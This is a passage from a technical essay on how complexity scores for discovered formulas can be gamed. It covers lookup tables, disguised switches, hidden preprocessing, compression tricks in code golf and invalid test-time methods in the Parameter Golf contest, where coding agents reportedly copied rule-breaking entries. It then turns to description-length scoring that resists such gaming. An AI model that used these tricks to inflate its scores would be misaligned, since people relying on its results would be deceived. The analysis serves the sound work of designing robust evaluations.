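The simplest branch is if(x > t, A, B), which gives A when x is above the threshold t and B otherwise. Max and min return the larger or smaller of two expressions, and sign jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Floor turns a steadily rising input into steps, and modulo restarts a count at regular intervals, as x mod 7 does for the days of the week.

The node count handles piecewise terms and built-in tables fairly well, because the expression tree contains every case. Suppose a formula stores the 100 readings of the damped oscillation, numbered from 0 to 99, as a chain: if(x = 0, r₀, if(x = 1, r₁, …)). Each reading except the last adds five nodes, so the formula has 496 nodes, compared with 11 for the true law.

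Patches are harder to notice when there are only a few. A straight line has 5 nodes, and patching five readings adds 25, which brings the total to 30, PySR's default complexity limit. If those five readings had the largest errors, the fit may improve a lot even though the formula explains nothing new.

### Switches without an if

Leaving "if" out of the base grammar doesn't prevent branches. The sigmoid

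s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(x − t)))

rises from 0 to 1 around t. With k = 20 and t = 49.5, it is within 0.0001 of 0 at reading 49 and within 0.0001 of 1 at reading 50. The expression A·s(x) + B·(1 − s(x)) then switches from B to A between those two readings. A steep tanh does the same, since it is a stretched and shifted sigmoid.

The complexity scores don't depend on how steep the switch is. The sigmoid has 10 nodes whether k is 0.05 (a gentle curve) or 20 (a steep one). Kommenda's recursive score is 516 in both cases, far below the damped oscillation's 8,515.

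A narrow Gaussian can patch a single reading. The term h·exp(−10·(x − c)²) adds h at reading c and less than 0.0001·h at its neighbours. It uses 10 nodes, including the plus sign that attaches it, which is twice as many as a patch made with "if".

Multiplying by an indicator term, which is 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, also creates a branch. In Python, (x > 30)*(x < 40)*A equals A when x is between 30 and 40, and 0 otherwise. The ten-symbol grammar from the first section can express such a switch without comparison operators. For nonzero u, |u| equals exp(0.5·log(u·u)), and u/|u| is the sign of u. A scorer therefore has to look for branches in a formula's behaviour as well as in its list of operators.

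All these disguises still add nodes for every case. The hat function r·max(0, 1 − |x − c|) is a triangle that reaches height r at reading c and falls to zero at the readings on either side. A sum of 100 hat functions joins all the readings of the damped oscillation with straight lines. It has 1,099 nodes, and each further reading would add 11.

### The same table in Python

Python can join the readings in the same way with one call to an interpolation function:

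```
np.interp(x, np.arange(100), params)
```

Another constructed example, `params[int(k*x)]`, picks one entry from `params`, an array of 100 fitted numbers. Here `k` is the number of readings per unit of `x`. The table gives hand counts.

| Formula | Parser nodes | Expression-tree nodes when written out |
|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillation | 28 | 11 |
| np.interp(x, np.arange(100), params) | 15 | 1,099, as hat functions |
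| params[int(k*x)] | 13 | 496, as a chain of ifs |
| ord("…"[x]), with 100 characters in the quotation marks | 8 | 496, as a chain of ifs |

The array holds 1,000 bits at 10 bits per entry, so it compresses the readings no more than a lookup constant does. The code would stay the same length for 100,000 readings.

A numerical optimiser can easily fill an array, unlike a lookup constant, because each entry affects only the predictions around its own reading. The language model can write the line of code without seeing the data, and the optimiser then copies the readings into the array.

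The last row of the table instead stores the readings in a string, which Python's parser counts as one node regardless of length. The ord function turns a character into its code number, and since there are more than a million possible codes, one character can hold a 10-bit reading. The model would have to know the readings to write this string. A list of numbers in the code would be easier to catch, because it adds at least one parser node per entry.

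### What language-model systems allow

*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a language model writes formulas as Python functions. The system limits each program to 10 fitted parameters, 30 seconds of running time and 2 gigabytes of memory. *LLM-SRBench* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, applies the same limits when it runs LLM-SR.

LLM-SR scores programs only on their fit. Length matters only when the system picks examples for the next prompt, where it favours shorter programs among those with the same score. The parameter limit is therefore the main obstacle to a fitted table. The limit would stop a table from fitting the damped oscillation, which swings ten times in 100 readings, because ten points joined by straight lines can't follow ten swings. But ten points could fit a slowly bending curve quite well.

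The limit applies to the parameter array, not to numbers written into the code. One program that LLM-SR found for the stretching of aluminium has ten parameters plus a tanh switch with the numbers 10 and 5 written into its steepness. A model could also hide a table in the code if it had access to the readings, but LLM-SR's example prompts contain only a description of the problem, the evaluation code and earlier programs. The limit may not have held in every case, since a printed program for bacterial growth unpacks 12 parameters.

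MOT-SR builds on LLM-SR, and its parser count would rate a table as simpler than the true law, but another of its objectives penalizes a fitted table. Wang and colleagues split the training data into central and outer regions, fit the constants only on the central one, and score the error on both. With the damped oscillation, about half the entries in a fitted table would keep their starting values, and the outer error would be large. A table stored as text would escape this check because it needs no fitting.

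More recently, *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same freedom to write programs when searching for equations. Its main comparison reports accuracy and how much the programs differ from one another, and neither measure penalises a long table.

The evidence that models store answers for known inputs comes from ordinary programming, such as the 2,900-line hash table in SpecBench. Counting the nodes in the parsed code would have caught that table, because each written-out entry adds nodes. There seems to be no published case of an equation-discovery system storing answers this way.

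### Regimes that are real

Some systems do follow different rules in different ranges. Ice warms steadily until it reaches its melting point, then stays at that temperature until it has melted. Fluid in a pipe moves in smooth layers at low speed (laminar flow) and in swirls at high speed (turbulent flow). The friction factor, which describes how strongly the pipe resists the flow, is roughly

if(R < 2300, 64/R, 0.316/R^0.25)

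for a smooth pipe. R is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. This law has 12 nodes.

A shop may also need a capped ordering rule such as

min(q, max(0, S − x)),

where x is the current stock, S the target and q the most that one delivery can bring. The rule has 7 nodes and three regimes: order nothing, order up to the target, or order a full delivery.

The aluminium data in LLM-SR come from tensile tests at six temperatures between 20 and 300 °C. The metal first stretches elastically, meaning that it would spring back if released, then deforms permanently and finally breaks. Wang and colleagues give a widely used approximation for this behaviour, which multiplies a hardening term by a factor that falls with temperature. The hardening term is A + B·εⁿ, where ε is the strain (how far the metal has stretched relative to its length). The formula avoids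 a branch by leaving out the elastic regime, so at zero strain it gives a stress of A times the temperature factor instead of zero.

### Telling a regime from a patch

A useful check compares the number of readings in each branch with the number of constants that only that branch uses. In a well-sampled pipe experiment, dozens of readings support the laminar branch, whose single constant, 64, also follows from theory. In the chain of ifs, each branch has one reading and one constant, so the chain's perfect fit is not evidence for the formula.

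To detect disguised switches, the scorer can delete a term and count how many predictions change by more than the measurement noise. Deleting a narrow Gaussian changes one prediction, and deleting some terms changes none. For example, LLM-SR's 12-parameter program for bacterial growth applies a correction when S/(Kₛ + S) is greater than 1, where S is the concentration of food. If Kₛ is positive, as it is in the standard growth law, the fraction is always less than 1, so the correction never applies and only adds length and complexity.

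A real threshold usually has a meaning outside the dataset or reappears in new data. For example, flow becomes turbulent near R = 2,300 in ordinary pipes of different widths, whether they carry water, oil or air. A threshold placed to isolate one bad reading will probably move when someone repeats the experiment.

Labels in the code can't replace this check. Another LLM-SR program for the aluminium data, written by GPT-3.5, uses two sigmoids to blend formulas for regions labelled "elastic", "plastic" and "failure". Both sigmoids have the same threshold, k₉, so the metal would begin to deform permanently and to fail at the same strain. If both sigmoids rise with strain, the plastic formula never gets more than half the total weight. The program also adds k₉ to the stress in the failure region, so the optimiser can't fit k₉ to the transition alone.

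The program still predicted the curve at 200 °C, which Shojaee and colleagues had kept out of the search, better than PySR's formula did. Its squared error, as a fraction of the variation in the data, was 0.052, compared with 0.130 for PySR's formula. A formula can therefore transfer to new conditions even when its regimes don't match their names.

Errors near a boundary also help distinguish a real change of regime from a patch. Between Reynolds numbers of about 2,300 and 4,000, pipe flow often alternates between smooth and turbulent, so measurements scatter and a two-regime law fits them poorly. When a formula patches in readings, its errors are well below the measurement noise inside the patch and ordinary just outside it.

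A jump at the boundary is not suspicious in itself. At R = 2,300, the pipe law jumps from 0.028 to 0.046.

A table has a boundary at every reading, so the scorer should test it between readings, where its errors form a pattern that the true law's do not. Halfway between two readings of the damped oscillation, np.interp is wrong by up to about 5% of the swing, or around 25 of the instrument's 1,024 levels if the first swing fills its range. The staircase from params[int(k*x)] is wrong by up to about 31%.

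### Charging for thresholds and branches

The scorer should count every entry of an array as a node and a fitted constant. This adds 100 nodes to each of the two formulas that use `params` and removes their advantage. A stricter rule would require every index to be a number written in the code, which would allow `params[3]` but reject `params[int(k*x)]`. The final LLM-SR programs for aluminium and bacterial growth would pass, because they give each parameter its own name. Text, dictionaries and interpolation calls need similar treatment.

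Forbidding multi-line programs would be simpler, but it can make the search worse. When Shojaee and colleagues restricted the model to single-line expressions on an oscillator problem, the error outside the training range rose from 0.00004 to 0.0043. The true law has no branches and fits on one line, so writing programs must have helped the search in some way other than allowing branches or longer formulas.

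A complexity score should include the information used to choose a threshold. In if(x > t, A, B), the system can place t in any of the 99 gaps between 100 readings and keep the best position. Specifying that choice takes log₂(99), or about 6.6 bits, the same as two symbols from a ten-symbol grammar. A scorer that counts t as one node should therefore count it as two.

Max and min don't need this extra penalty, because they switch where their two expressions cross. The capped ordering rule switches at x = S and x = S − q, and the scorer has already counted both S and q. A sigmoid that goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between neighbouring readings should get the same complexity score as an "if" with a free threshold. A flat penalty on every nonlinear operator, like the one in the inventory-policy study, doesn't reflect these differences.

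The pipe law is a case where a free threshold justifies the complexity it adds. The formula max(64/R, 0.316/R^0.25) has 9 nodes, but its two curves cross at R ≈ 1,190, so it switches to the turbulent rule too early. At R = 2,000 it predicts a friction factor of 0.047 instead of 0.032. The version with "if" scores 13 after the added penalty, four more than the version with max, and it corrects every reading between 1,190 and 2,300. A patch made with "if" would add six points to the score and correct only one reading.

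## Complexity moved outside what is counted

Every complexity score covers only part of a calculation, usually one expression tree or the code of one function. The predictions also depend on other parts, such as the script that prepares the data, the software libraries and anything the system stores during the test. A system can lower its score by moving structure into these other parts, even if the scorer counts every branch and constant in the part it scores.

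### A formula disguised as an input variable

Suppose a preparation script adds a column to the readings of the damped oscillation:

z = exp(b·x)·cos(c·x),

with the fitted values of b and c already inserted. The search program then treats z like any measured quantity and returns

y = a·z.

The predictions are the same as before, but every score falls.

| Score | Input x | Input z |
|---|---|---|
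| Node count | 11 | 3 |
| Weighted node count | 15 | 3 |
| Fitted constants | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 36 | 5 |
| Combined score | 25 | 7 |

This resembles the custom operator g, but the scorer can't undo it by expansion. It has a definition for g but receives z only as a column of 100 numbers. A measured column would contain noise, so z's exact dependence on x is a clue that z was computed. To find that dependence, the scorer would have to search for a formula for every input column.

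The script can also move complexity out of the count by redefining the output. If it divides each reading by exp(b·x), the search only has to find a·cos(c·x), which has 6 nodes. The division also changes the accuracy score. With b = −0.0214, it magnifies the measurement error in the last reading about eightfold, so the fit depends mostly on the late, small swings.

Scientists prepare data for good reasons, and some prepared variables are harmless. The pipe law in the previous section takes as its input the Reynolds number R, density × speed × diameter / viscosity. R has 7 nodes when written out, and the law uses it three times, so the 12-node law becomes 30 nodes in the measured quantities. But R is an established quantity with no fitted numbers in its definition, whereas z contains two numbers that came from the readings.

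A scorer could accept a fixed list of established variables and count any other preparation step as part of the formula, including some routine ones. For example, many programs standardise an input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This turns x into (x − m)/s, which adds four nodes, two of them constants, wherever x appears.

### Helper code, interpreters and simplifiers

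The damped oscillation has 28 parser nodes as a line of Python. If the system puts that line in a function f in another file, the counted code is f(x), which has 5. It can also put the formula in quotation marks:

```
eval("a*np.exp(b*x)*np.cos(c*x)")
```

A formula passed to eval as text has 4 parser nodes by a hand count, because the parser counts the text as one node and eval turns it into a calculation only when the program runs.

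A formula can look up the answers in data that comes with the programming language. The language R includes, under the name co2, the carbon dioxide record that *spfit* stored in one long constant. The expression co2[x] returns the value for any month in the record and contains no numbers.

A simplifier creates a different gap if the scorer measures accuracy before simplification and complexity afterwards. Consider

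A + B·x/√(x·x).

For positive x, the square root equals x, so a simplifier that assumes positive variables reduces the formula to A + B and merges the two into one constant. But if the data include negative values of x, the original formula is a step function that jumps from A − B to A + B at zero. The scorer would then measure the accuracy of the 10-node step function but the complexity of a single constant. It can avoid this by computing both scores from the simplified formula.

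All these examples are constructed. The best-documented real cases come from contests in which people and AI agents competed to make programs or models small.

### Compressed programs in code golf

Code golf is the pastime of solving programming tasks with as little code as possible. Entrants in the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship wrote Python programs for 400 puzzles, each asking for a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A correct program earned 2,500 points minus its length in bytes, with a minimum of 1 point, according to Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER THUNDER (2025), in *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*, the slides of the fourth-place team.

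Python's standard library includes several decompressors, and their code didn't count towards a program's length. Entrants could therefore store a long program as compressed data, with a short instruction to unpack and run it. Shibata (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, describes how one team also rewrote its programs to suit the compressor. The compressed format replaces repeated passages with pointers to earlier copies and gives common characters shorter codes. The team renamed variables so that a few characters became very common, which cut one compressed program from 225 bytes to 221. It used a genetic algorithm to combine this renaming with several ways of optimising the compressed file directly.

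Together these methods made the compressed files about 5–10% smaller. Compared with zlib, the standard compressor, they gained roughly 700 points over about 50 tasks, or about 14 bytes per task.

Kohei and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They told the models to write "compressible" code, with repetitive patterns and consistent names, rather than merely short code. A program could then score higher even if its uncompressed code was longer.

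NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* (2025) expresses the hope that concise programs "emphasizing robustness and simplicity" could become reference solutions for the puzzles. A compressed entry, however, gives the reader one line of Python and a string of unreadable bytes. Unpacking it recovers a program, but its variable names were chosen to compress well.

The byte count was a better measure of information because it included all the compressed data, and zlib contains only a general method for removing repetition, not answers to the puzzles. Renaming variables still counts as gaming under the definition used here, since it lowers the score without changing the calculation, but it saved little. A parser count would be a much worse measure for the same entries, because `exec(zlib.decompress(b'…'))` has 9 parser nodes by a hand count, whatever program the compressed data contain.

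### Memory built during the test

Parameter Golf, a competition that ran from March to April 2026, ranked models by accuracy and limited their weights and code to 16 megabytes. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen web text using the model's predictions. If a model gives the next token (a word or part of one) a probability of 1/2, that token takes 1 bit, and at a probability of 0.01 it takes 6.6 bits. Guessing every byte at random scores 8. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of the submissions, found that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 in six weeks.

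The size limit didn't cover anything a model built during the test. A guide to the contest on Mintlify encouraged "creative evaluation strategies" within ten minutes of computing time. One early gain came from scoring the text in overlapping windows, which gave the model more of the preceding text for each prediction. This lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model, but required 16 times as much computation.

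An n-gram cache adds memory that takes up none of the 16 million bytes. It is a table that records which token followed each short sequence of tokens, and the program fills it in as it reads the test text. This is fair only if the table uses text the model has already predicted, and not the token the model is about to predict. Someone decoding the text from the model's predictions would already have recovered those earlier passages and could build the same table.

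Some popular entries broke this rule. *Parameter Golf*, leon2k2k2k's account of the contest, describes an n-gram method that checked whether the next token continued the current word before deciding whether to offer a prediction. A related group of entries produced probabilities that added up to more than 1. They combined the model with an older compression method that predicts single bytes, so they had to convert each token's probability into probabilities for its bytes. For an n-byte token with probability p, they gave each byte p^(1/n). Suppose a model gives ten two-byte tokens a probability of 0.1 each. Each token then adds √0.1, or about 0.32, to the probability of its first byte, so the first-byte probabilities total about 3.2. These entries claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0, but according to leon2k2k2k, the method did worse than the baseline once the arithmetic was corrected.

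Maio, an entrant, writes in the diary *Return to the Competition* that the organisers banned n-gram caches retroactively on 27 March, which put Maio's score of 0.9642 at risk. An unofficial copy of a discussion on GitHub (2026), where entrants submitted their work, supports a narrower claim. In it, valerio-oai, who appears to be an organiser, rejects an entry because its hashed n-gram cache looked ahead to the target token and didn't correct the probabilities properly. These objections apply only to faulty caches, and leon2k2k2k reports that the final record included a corrected n-gram method. OpenAI's review of the contest doesn't mention a ban.

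It is hard to tell how much valid n-gram methods helped. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 and found that those using one n-gram method scored 0.080 better on average than the rest. They call this the clearest independent gain in the contest. But since the other entries also scored below 1.10, the n-gram entries must have averaged less than 1.02, which is better than any verified score. The estimate therefore depends on unverified claims. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries scoring below 0.9 because they suspected test data had leaked into them, but invalid entries between 0.9 and 1.02 could have remained.

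Maio then tried a technique called SLOT, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits a small set of corrections to each passage of the test. Its strongest form fitted 1,536 numbers for every 96 tokens, or 16 per token, and none of them counted towards the size limit. It fitted these numbers to the same tokens that it then scored. A slightly weaker form scored 0.7406. Maio reports that the method lost 95% of its gain when it was changed to use only earlier text. But the scores printed for that test, 1.1775 with the corrections and 1.1602 without, would mean that the corrections made the predictions slightly worse.

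Invalid methods spread because they scored well. OpenAI reports that most entrants used coding agents, which sometimes copied ideas from entries that broke the rules and built on them. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, so the organisers had to build a bot to flag entries for human review. Just before the deadline, several entries beat the record by wide margins because they shared a data script that put 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents into the training set. According to leon2k2k2k, most of those entrants had copied the script from earlier entries without knowing about the fault.

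### Counting the decompressor

The contest's instructions on GitHub also forbade entrants from compressing part of the test text into their 16 million bytes. Size carried no penalty up to that limit, so an entrant with spare bytes could otherwise have used them to store answers.

The Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia text, uses a sum instead of a limit. Bell, in *The Hutter Prize*, a podcast episode about the contest, reads out the rule: an entry's size is

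S = S₁ + S₂,

where S₁ is the size of the compressor and S₂ the size of an archive that unpacks itself. The archive contains the decompressor, so moving text from the compressed data into the decompressor saves nothing. An entrant wins a share of €500,000 by getting S below the current record of about 110.8 million bytes, and each 1% improvement is worth €5,000. Gzip, a common compression program, gets the file down to only about 322 million bytes.

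The archive must also reproduce the original file exactly. This rules out the invalid methods from Parameter Golf, because a decompressor doesn't have the next token yet, and probabilities that add up to 3.2 can't produce a decodable code. An equivalent test for formulas would run the submitted files on a clean machine with only the raw inputs and require them to reproduce the claimed predictions. Everything in those files would then count toward the complexity score, including the script that computes z.

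The archive runs on Windows or Linux, and even this rule doesn't count the operating system. An older challenge shows how information can end up there. In 2001, Mike Goldman offered $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data so that the compressed file and its decompressor together took up fewer bytes than the original. Random data contain no patterns, so this should have been practically impossible. Patrick Craig asked whether he could send several compressed files instead of one, and Goldman agreed.

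Craig then split the file at occurrences of a particular byte and left that byte out at each split. His decompressor was a short script that joined the pieces and put the missing byte back between them. Counted by file size, the pieces and the script together were smaller than the original file. But the computer also had to record where each piece ended, which took more space than the one byte saved at each split. Goldman refused to pay, arguing that Craig had hidden the information in the file system.

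Splitting data into files can hide part of a formula in the same way. Suppose a system sorts the pipe measurements into two files, one for Reynolds numbers below 2,300 and one for the rest. It can then report two short laws, 64/R with 3 nodes and 0.316/R^0.25 with 5. The other 4 of the original 12 nodes, which make up the "if" and its threshold test, are now in the rule that sorts the measurements. A scorer should therefore count that rule too.

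### A language model as a codebook

Bell also mentions a language model that compressed text better than any record holder but couldn't win the Hutter Prize, because the model's own size counts toward the total. A model with 8 billion parameters, like the Llama model in MOT-SR, takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is 16 times the size of the file to be compressed.

Complexity scores for formulas do not include the language model that proposes them. A model trained on physics textbooks may write down the formula for damped oscillation as soon as the prompt mentions a weight on a spring. In effect, it has a codebook in which a few words of description stand for a whole formula. The formula's node count is still 11, but the count no longer shows how much of the formula came from the data.

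This prior knowledge can make a good fit more convincing. Suppose the model lists 100 formulas from the description alone, before anyone takes a reading, and one of them fits. Only 100 formulas had a chance to fit by accident, compared with up to 10¹¹ strings of 11 symbols. Picking one formula from the list takes 6.6 bits, while writing out 11 symbols from a ten-symbol grammar takes about 37. A good fit would be strong evidence even for a 200-node formula, as long as it was one of only 100 candidates. (Any constants fitted afterwards still add their own bits.)

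The argument depends on the list being independent of the readings. Scientists have published formulas for the carbon dioxide record for decades, and a model may have learned from some of them. Its first 100 suggestions would then already reflect the data, and a good fit to the same record would add little evidence. Measurements made after the model's training ended would be a fairer test.

A scorer could try to include the codebook by measuring complexity as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the language model gives the formula. Familiar formulas would then score as simple. But some systems, such as the one by Wang, Li and colleagues, train their language model during the search, so they could lower any formula's complexity score by training the model to repeat it. To prevent this, the scorer would need a separate model, fixed before the data arrived.

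Researchers could run a search program without a language model on the same readings to find out whether the data or the model's knowledge determined the formula. If the program finds no other formula that is as short and fits as well, the data alone support the choice. If it finds several such formulas, the model's choice among them came from its training. Benchmarks that guard against memorised formulas address a related question about whole systems.

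Prior knowledge can also lead to the correct formula when the complexity score favors a wrong one. If the readings cover only a small part of the first swing, the parabola p + x·(q + r·x) fits about as well as the damped oscillation and has 9 nodes instead of 11. A scorer based only on fit and node count would rank the parabola higher, even though it predicts that the weight will keep moving away forever. A model that uses prior knowledge of springs would choose the damped oscillation, although the readings alone don't yet justify the extra 2 nodes.

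## Charging for every part in bits

A two-part code treats formulas as the Hutter Prize treats compressed text: every part of the message counts toward the total. Imagine sending the 100 readings of the damped oscillation to someone who knows only the base grammar and the times of the readings. The first part of the message gives the formula and its constants. The second gives the errors, the differences between predictions and readings, so the receiver can rebuild the record exactly. The description length is the total,

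L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H),

where D is the data, H the formula, L(H) the length of the first part and L(D|H) the length of the second.

The minimum description length principle is to choose the formula with the shortest total message. Accuracy and simplicity are then both measured in bits, so nobody has to set a weight β for complexity or pick a formula from a Pareto front. The previous section ended with a 9-node parabola that fits the start of the first swing about as well as the 11-node damped oscillation. At 4 bits per node, the two extra nodes add 8 bits, so the damped oscillation has the shorter total message once it saves more than 8 bits on the errors.

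### The damped oscillation in bits

Suppose the base grammar has 16 symbols, including a placeholder for constants, so that each node takes 4 bits. The receiver knows how many inputs each operator needs and can therefore tell where the formula ends. Suppose also that the measurement noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two of the instrument's 1,024 levels. An efficient code gives common errors short codes and rare ones long codes. Its average length per reading is

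log₂(2·√(2πe)) ≈ 3.05 bits,

or about 305 bits for the whole record. The table compares the messages.

| Message | Formula | Constants | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damped oscillation | 44 | 30 | 305 | 379 |
| g(x), definition free | 8 | 0 | 305 | 313 |
| g(x), definition charged | 52 | 30 | 305 | 387 |
| One-constant lookup formula | 44 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,044 |

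Writing the law with the custom operator g takes 66 fewer bits than writing it out in full if the definition of g isn't counted, but 8 more bits once the message includes that definition.

The lookup formula, which unpacks the readings from the digits of θ, is longer than the raw data. Storing fewer digits leaves the total length the same, because if θ holds only 6 bits of each reading, the other 4 have to go into the errors. The chain of ifs from the section on built-in tables is even longer, because its 496 nodes alone take 1,984 bits.

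These figures rest on several simplifications. The 305 bits are an average, and the actual number varies by about 10 bits from one record to another. The noise level would take a few more bits to send. The table favours the lookup formula, because it leaves out the bits for the formula's numbers 2 and τ and assumes that 10 bits per reading reproduce the record exactly. The raw readings could also be sent in fewer bits, because the later swings are small. A code that allowed for this might need a little over 800 bits, still more than twice the total for the damped oscillation.

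### How many digits a constant needs

The table gives each constant 10 bits by assumption. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, derive the number from the data. Their program, ESR, generates every formula up to a maximum node count and ranks the formulas by

L(D) = −log ℒ(θ̂) + k·log n − (p/2)·log 3 + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½·log Iᵢᵢ + log |θ̂ᵢ|).

The logarithms are natural, so the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The terms are as follows:

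- −log ℒ(θ̂) is the length of the errors. ℒ is the probability that the formula gives to the data, and θ̂ stands for the best-fitting constants.
- k·log n is the length of the expression tree, with k nodes and n different symbols.
- Σ log cⱼ pays for whole numbers that appear when the program simplifies a formula, such as the 2 in 2x.
- The remaining terms pay for the p fitted constants.

To send a constant θ, the sender rounds it to a multiple of some step Δ and transmits the number of steps, which takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for the sign. A larger step makes this number shorter but the predictions worse. The Fisher information I measures how quickly the fit deteriorates as θ moves away from its best value. Rounding adds I·Δ²/24 nats to the errors on average, so the best step minimises

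I·Δ²/24 − log Δ,

which gives Δ = √(12/I). Substituting this step into the cost of the constants produces the last terms of the formula. (The formula leaves out the rounding loss itself, which averages half a nat per constant.)

For the damped oscillation with a = 512 levels, b = −0.0214 and c = 0.628, this rule assigns 9.0 bits to a, 8.3 to b and 13.2 to c, including the signs. The total of 30.5 bits is close to the 30 assumed above. The frequency c needs the most bits because an error in it builds up over ten swings.

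The same rule counts the bits in the lookup constant without any special provision. In the lookup formula, the angle inside the sine for the last reading changes 2⁹⁹⁰ times as fast as arcsin√θ. Predicting that reading to within the noise therefore takes about 1,000 bits of θ.

If the best step is larger than the constant itself, the constant is indistinguishable from zero given the data. Its length in bits would then be negative before adding the sign bit. Bartlett and colleagues set such a constant to zero, recalculate the fit and count one constant fewer.

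### Prices that miss the digits

With more readings from the same experiment, the Fisher information grows in proportion to their number N, so each constant gains half a bit of precision every time N doubles. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, keeps only this growth. As given by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, it is

BIC = −2·log ℒ(θ̂) + (K + 1)·log N,

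where K is the number of fitted constants and the extra 1 is for the noise level. Dividing by two gives a description length in which each constant costs ½·log N nats. For 100 readings, that is 3.3 bits, whether the constant is a frequency or a lookup constant with 301 digits.

With the BIC, the lookup formula can beat the damped oscillation by any margin. The scorer estimates the noise level from the errors, so halving all the errors saves one bit per reading, or 100 bits in total. A longer lookup constant can keep halving them without increasing the complexity penalty. To prevent this, the penalty has to include the constant's digits. Giving no credit for a fit finer than the instrument's levels also limits the gain, but doesn't remove it.

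The approximation is at fault. The full Bayesian calculation averages the fit over all values of the constants, and almost every value of θ fits terribly, so the average for the lookup formula would be tiny. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also give a version of the BIC with a Fisher information term, which would restore most of the missing penalty. In *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023) adapt another Bayesian method to formulas. It adds a penalty of only ¼·log N nats per constant. They note that it doesn't penalise finely tuned constants and that this may be undesirable.

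Such scores already serve as training targets. Bastiani, Kirby and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Deep Symbolic Regression with Robust Risk-Seeking Policy Gradients*, train a formula-writing network on a reward based on the BIC. They chose it partly because it adds no settings to tune and is closely related to description length. That relation holds for ordinary constants but not for lookup constants.

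Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, charge for constants by size. Their search program gives a whole number m a length of log₂(1 + |m|) bits and a real number r a length of

½·log₂(1 + (r/ε)²), with ε = 2⁻³⁰.

A formula with n different operators and variables, used k times in all, takes another k·log₂ n bits. For example, m·v·v/2 uses four different operators and variables six times in all and contains the number 2, so it takes 6·2 + log₂ 3 ≈ 13.6 bits. The program saves bits by replacing a fitted 2.0000003, which takes 31 bits, with 2, which takes 1.6.

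But the real-number rule assigns about 30 bits to any constant near 1, however many digits the program uses in its predictions. Bartlett and colleagues object that this precision is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the data. The table shows how many bits each method assigns to the formula and its constants, excluding the errors.

| Method | Damped oscillation | One-constant lookup formula |
|---|---|---|
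| 4 bits per node, every digit charged | 74 | 1,044 |
| ESR | 56 | about 1,040 |
| BIC | 10 | 3 |
| AI Feynman 2.0 | 109 | 58 |

The last two methods give the lookup formula a lower complexity score than the true law. AI Feynman's own numbers are too short to hold 1,000 bits, so the row describes its complexity rule applied in a scorer that allows longer numbers. The rule would be sound if the scorer rounded each constant to a multiple of ε before calculating the errors.

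### Why a short message is rarely luck

There are only 2ᵇ strings of b bits, so at most 2ᵇ formulas can have a b-bit code, with their constants included. Likewise, each message decodes to one record, so at most 2³⁷⁹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records can have a 379-bit message. The chance that a random record has one is therefore at most 2⁻⁶²¹, or less than one in 10¹⁸⁶.

This limit doesn't depend on how the system found the formula or how many others it tried. It also covers ways of hiding complexity that nobody has thought of yet. Whatever the method, the receiver has to rebuild the readings from the message and the fixed grammar, and there are too few short messages for every possible set of readings to have one.

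The argument rules out luck, but it doesn't prove that the formula is the true law. When Bartlett and colleagues applied ESR to 32 measurements of the universe's expansion rate, nearly 40 formulas had a shorter description than the Friedmann equation, the standard law. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, puts the best one 7.12 nats ahead, or odds of about 1,240 to 1. He considers it premature to reject the Friedmann equation, because the two formulas behave almost identically over the range of the data and the simpler one has the shorter code. With more data, accuracy would count for more relative to code length.

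### What a short formula promises about new data

Counting also gives a limit on errors in new measurements. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved an early version in 1987 under the name Occam's razor. Call a reading a miss if it falls outside a fixed band around the prediction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula in the language satisfies

true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)),

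where b is the length of the formula and its constants in bits.

The proof starts with one formula chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true miss rate exceeds the measured rate by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). The proof then covers all formulas together by giving each one a share δ·2⁻ᵇ of the permitted failure probability δ. In a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the values 2⁻ᵇ add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. Setting exp(−2Nt²) equal to a formula's share and solving for t gives the bound.

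For the damped oscillation, with 74 bits, 100 readings and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.52. This guarantee is weak, because the formula could still miss about half of all new readings. With 10,000 readings the margin falls to about 0.055, even after giving each constant the 3.3 extra bits that the larger dataset justifies. For the lookup formula with 100 readings the margin is 1.9, which guarantees nothing because a miss rate can't exceed 1. More readings don't help, because the formula's constant gets longer with each reading it has to store.

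The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. If a system defines g after seeing the readings and then counts g(x) as 8 bits, the calculation gives a margin of 0.21, but the proof no longer applies because the shares of failure probability depend on a code that the system has changed to suit the readings. The bound also assumes that old and new readings are independent draws from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover predictions beyond the measured range.

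### A language chosen to fit

A description length depends on the chosen language, just as a node count depends on the base grammar. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a theorem that limits this dependence. Write K_U(D) for the length of the shortest program that prints the data D in a general-purpose programming language U. For any two such languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

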